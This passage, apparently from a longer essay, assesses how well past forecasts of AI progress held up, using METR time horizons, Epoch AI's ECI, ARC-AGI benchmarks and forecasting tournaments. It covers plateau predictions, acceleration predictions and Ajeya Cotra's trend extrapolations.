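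Marcus's 2022 essay also made a more durable point, that scaling laws are observations and might stop holding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of Kaplan's co-authors, said nearly the same thing in November 2024. He called the laws empirical regularities and said he would bet on them continuing, but wasn't certain they would.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 renewed the debate over whether progress was slowing. In the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport compared recent gains to a software update. He cited users' complaints and an Apple paper in which reasoning models' performance fell to zero on puzzles above a modest level of difficulty. If the sceptics were right, he wrote, AI would make steady but gradual advances, with dramatic change in a few fields such as programming. In a post of the same title on his own site, he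 went further and argued that training after the pre-training stage could bring incremental improvements but no more large leaps.

GPT-5 was on trend, and the ECI record rose another 12.5 points over the next ten months. On METR's tests, the time horizon went from a few hours to about a working week by November 2026. Newport's claim that the gains were narrow was better supported, since Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML.

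Marcus also told Newport that generative AI was a $50 billion market, or maybe $100 billion. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, about 4.8 times the figure a year earlier. Another year of the same growth would bring it to about $146 billion. But Marcus gave no date, so it is hard to say when his estimate would count as wrong.

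### Acceleration calls

Forecasts of rapid progress have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In March 2022, Marcus wrote in Nautilus that AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist. Deep learning was good at reading images but still made errors on rare cases, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's job.

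METR's tentative call in March 2025 did much better. METR had only about six models to go on, and rightly said only that the time horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, instead of every seven. In January 2026 it put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 109 days on the original tasks and 89 on the revised ones, so the original tasks are enough to show that the speed-up was real. For models since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an estimate of 131 days, just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211.

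That spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made the bolder prediction that time horizons would grow superexponentially. He had recently moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2028. He said that if the trend was already accelerating, this would become clear over the summer, and he would then expect AGI sooner.

According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks a milestone called the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the switch to METR's revised tasks, which had made the trend steeper. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved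 the team's dates slightly earlier again.

So far the prediction is half right. The doubling time fell well below seven months, but superexponential growth requires it to keep falling, and there is no sign that it is. It was 89 days (about 2.9 months) in METR's January estimate and about 3.6 months in reports of its November update, which used different tasks. In Naam's comparison, AI's progress on OpenAI's internal work also lagged far behind the pace in AI 2027, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote.

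The most extreme projection followed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its author converted the model's gain on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. If the horizon then doubled every month, seven more doublings would bring it to 11,136 hours by the end of the year, or more than five years of full-time work. The author didn't consider this likely and warned against putting much confidence in it.

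The projection's starting point of 87 hours was already too high. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Since 50% horizons have usually been four to six times as long as 80% horizons, that suggests a 50% horizon of roughly 12 to 19 hours. In November, METR estimated a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, for GPT-6 Astra, which is still less than half the projection's starting point.

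### Cotra's steady-trend forecast

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, published forecasts for the end of the year that mostly extended existing trends. The best ECI score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. Extending the long-run trend in the 50% time horizon gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, with a 60% range of 15 to about 40 hours.

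By March she thought the second number was much too low. In her correction on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

She also gave a reason why the horizon might soon rise sharply. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging task among several people, but most year-long software projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks each. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others did the pieces, and together they might handle projects of almost any length. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

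METR's November figure of about 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above her January forecast and 1.3 below her March one, so the January forecast was closer on a log scale. That could still change, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5 ECI points above GPT-6 Astra. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling, Fable 5.2's horizon would be about 80 hours, much closer to the March forecast. Its ECI score of 174 is also 5 points above her January prediction, although Epoch AI's change of method may account for part of the difference.

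Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, five that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't. She scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Of the five easier tasks, AI had clearly done two, beating a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel, and it was close to making four-minute films with a coherent plot. Nobody had documented a child's birthday party organised by AI. Of the five harder tasks, AI had arguably done only one, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, though the writing may not have met that standard. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

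She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but ten tasks are a weak basis for that estimate. She had expected AI to complete four of the easier ones by the end of December, which at an even rate would mean about 2.4 by mid-August. It had completed three. She had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

A year earlier, Cotra had made the opposite mistake in a survey, overestimating progress on almost every benchmark. But she underestimated progress on FrontierMath, where the top score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

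Extending a steady trend is even riskier when the forecast must also estimate how far the trend has to go. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" combined the growth in compute with guesses at how much compute AGI would take, partly based on the human brain, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the premises held up but that the date was about twenty years too late. The forecast hasn't resolved, so it can't yet be counted as right or wrong.

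### ARC-AGI-3 and low first scores

Sceptics and optimists alike can be tempted to treat a very low score on a new benchmark as a sign that success is years away. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When its makers, ARC Prize, launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. (The 70.3% is the better figure for a trend, because it doesn't mix a better model with a more helpful setup.)

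An S-shaped curve can rise this quickly without any acceleration in the underlying ability. Suppose the odds of success double every month on two tests. One starts at 0.9% and the other at 0.01%, so a headline could describe both scores as "under 1%":

| Months later | Test that starts at 0.9% | Test that starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 0.16% |
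| 6 | 36.8% | 0.64% |
| 8 | 69.9% | 2.5% |

Progress on both tests has been equally fast, but after eight months the first is mostly solved and the second still looks impossible. A forecaster can't tell from a score near zero which of the two a new benchmark resembles.

Several years of low scores can be just as misleading. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series, the best language models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and many people expected real progress to take years. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

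### Errors that recur

People who wrongly predicted a plateau mostly mistook a gap between releases, or one disappointing model, for a trend. They often had their facts right. GPT-4's rivals had caught up without overtaking it, and Orion was a disappointment. But they generalised from one company, or from pre-training alone, to the whole field. Lists of silly mistakes had a similar weakness, because they recorded what a model couldn't do on one date, not how fast it was improving.

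Forecasters who expected too much tended to assume that a fast rate of progress measured over a few months would continue. They also assumed that success on well-defined tasks would carry over to whole jobs, as Hinton did with radiology.

Both sides tend to give the latest release too much weight. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows prominent forecasters moving their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change, because anyone who expects to be more optimistic next month should be more optimistic now.

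Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a more careful revision. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above the author's expectations, but he treated this as only modest evidence because some models are bound to be large jumps. He revised his view more substantially when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again.

Ten or so famous calls are a small, selected sample. Marcus made or inspired most of the plateau calls, so they are closer to one argument repeated than to four independent failures. All of the calls since 2022 come from a period when capabilities kept rising, which favours anyone who expected more progress. The list can't yet include a correct prediction of a plateau that begins later, for example in 2027.

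### Studies of forecast accuracy

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this selection because the organisers fix the questions in advance and count every answer. In mid-2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to forecast results on benchmarks including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The results were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible, and progress exceeded forecasts again in the follow-up for 2023.

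Accounts differ on which forecasters underestimated progress the most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the largest underestimates came from superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress by more than other forecasters did.

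The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved. On AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
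| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but they were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they had no general bias against technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extrapolating the trend.

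Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress:

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
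| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open. The model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified score to about 72%, which made forecasting easier for later respondents. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified partly because some expected scores on the steep part of an S-curve to rise quickly to the top. The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

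People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. A person's good forecast of next year's benchmark scores is therefore little evidence that they are right about 2040.

The gap between forecasts and results may have reopened in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, and Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours 6 minutes came out before the survey closed. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. Models may already have reached that level.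 GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, which corresponds to between 7 and 10 hours at 80% if the usual ratio between the two horizons still holds.
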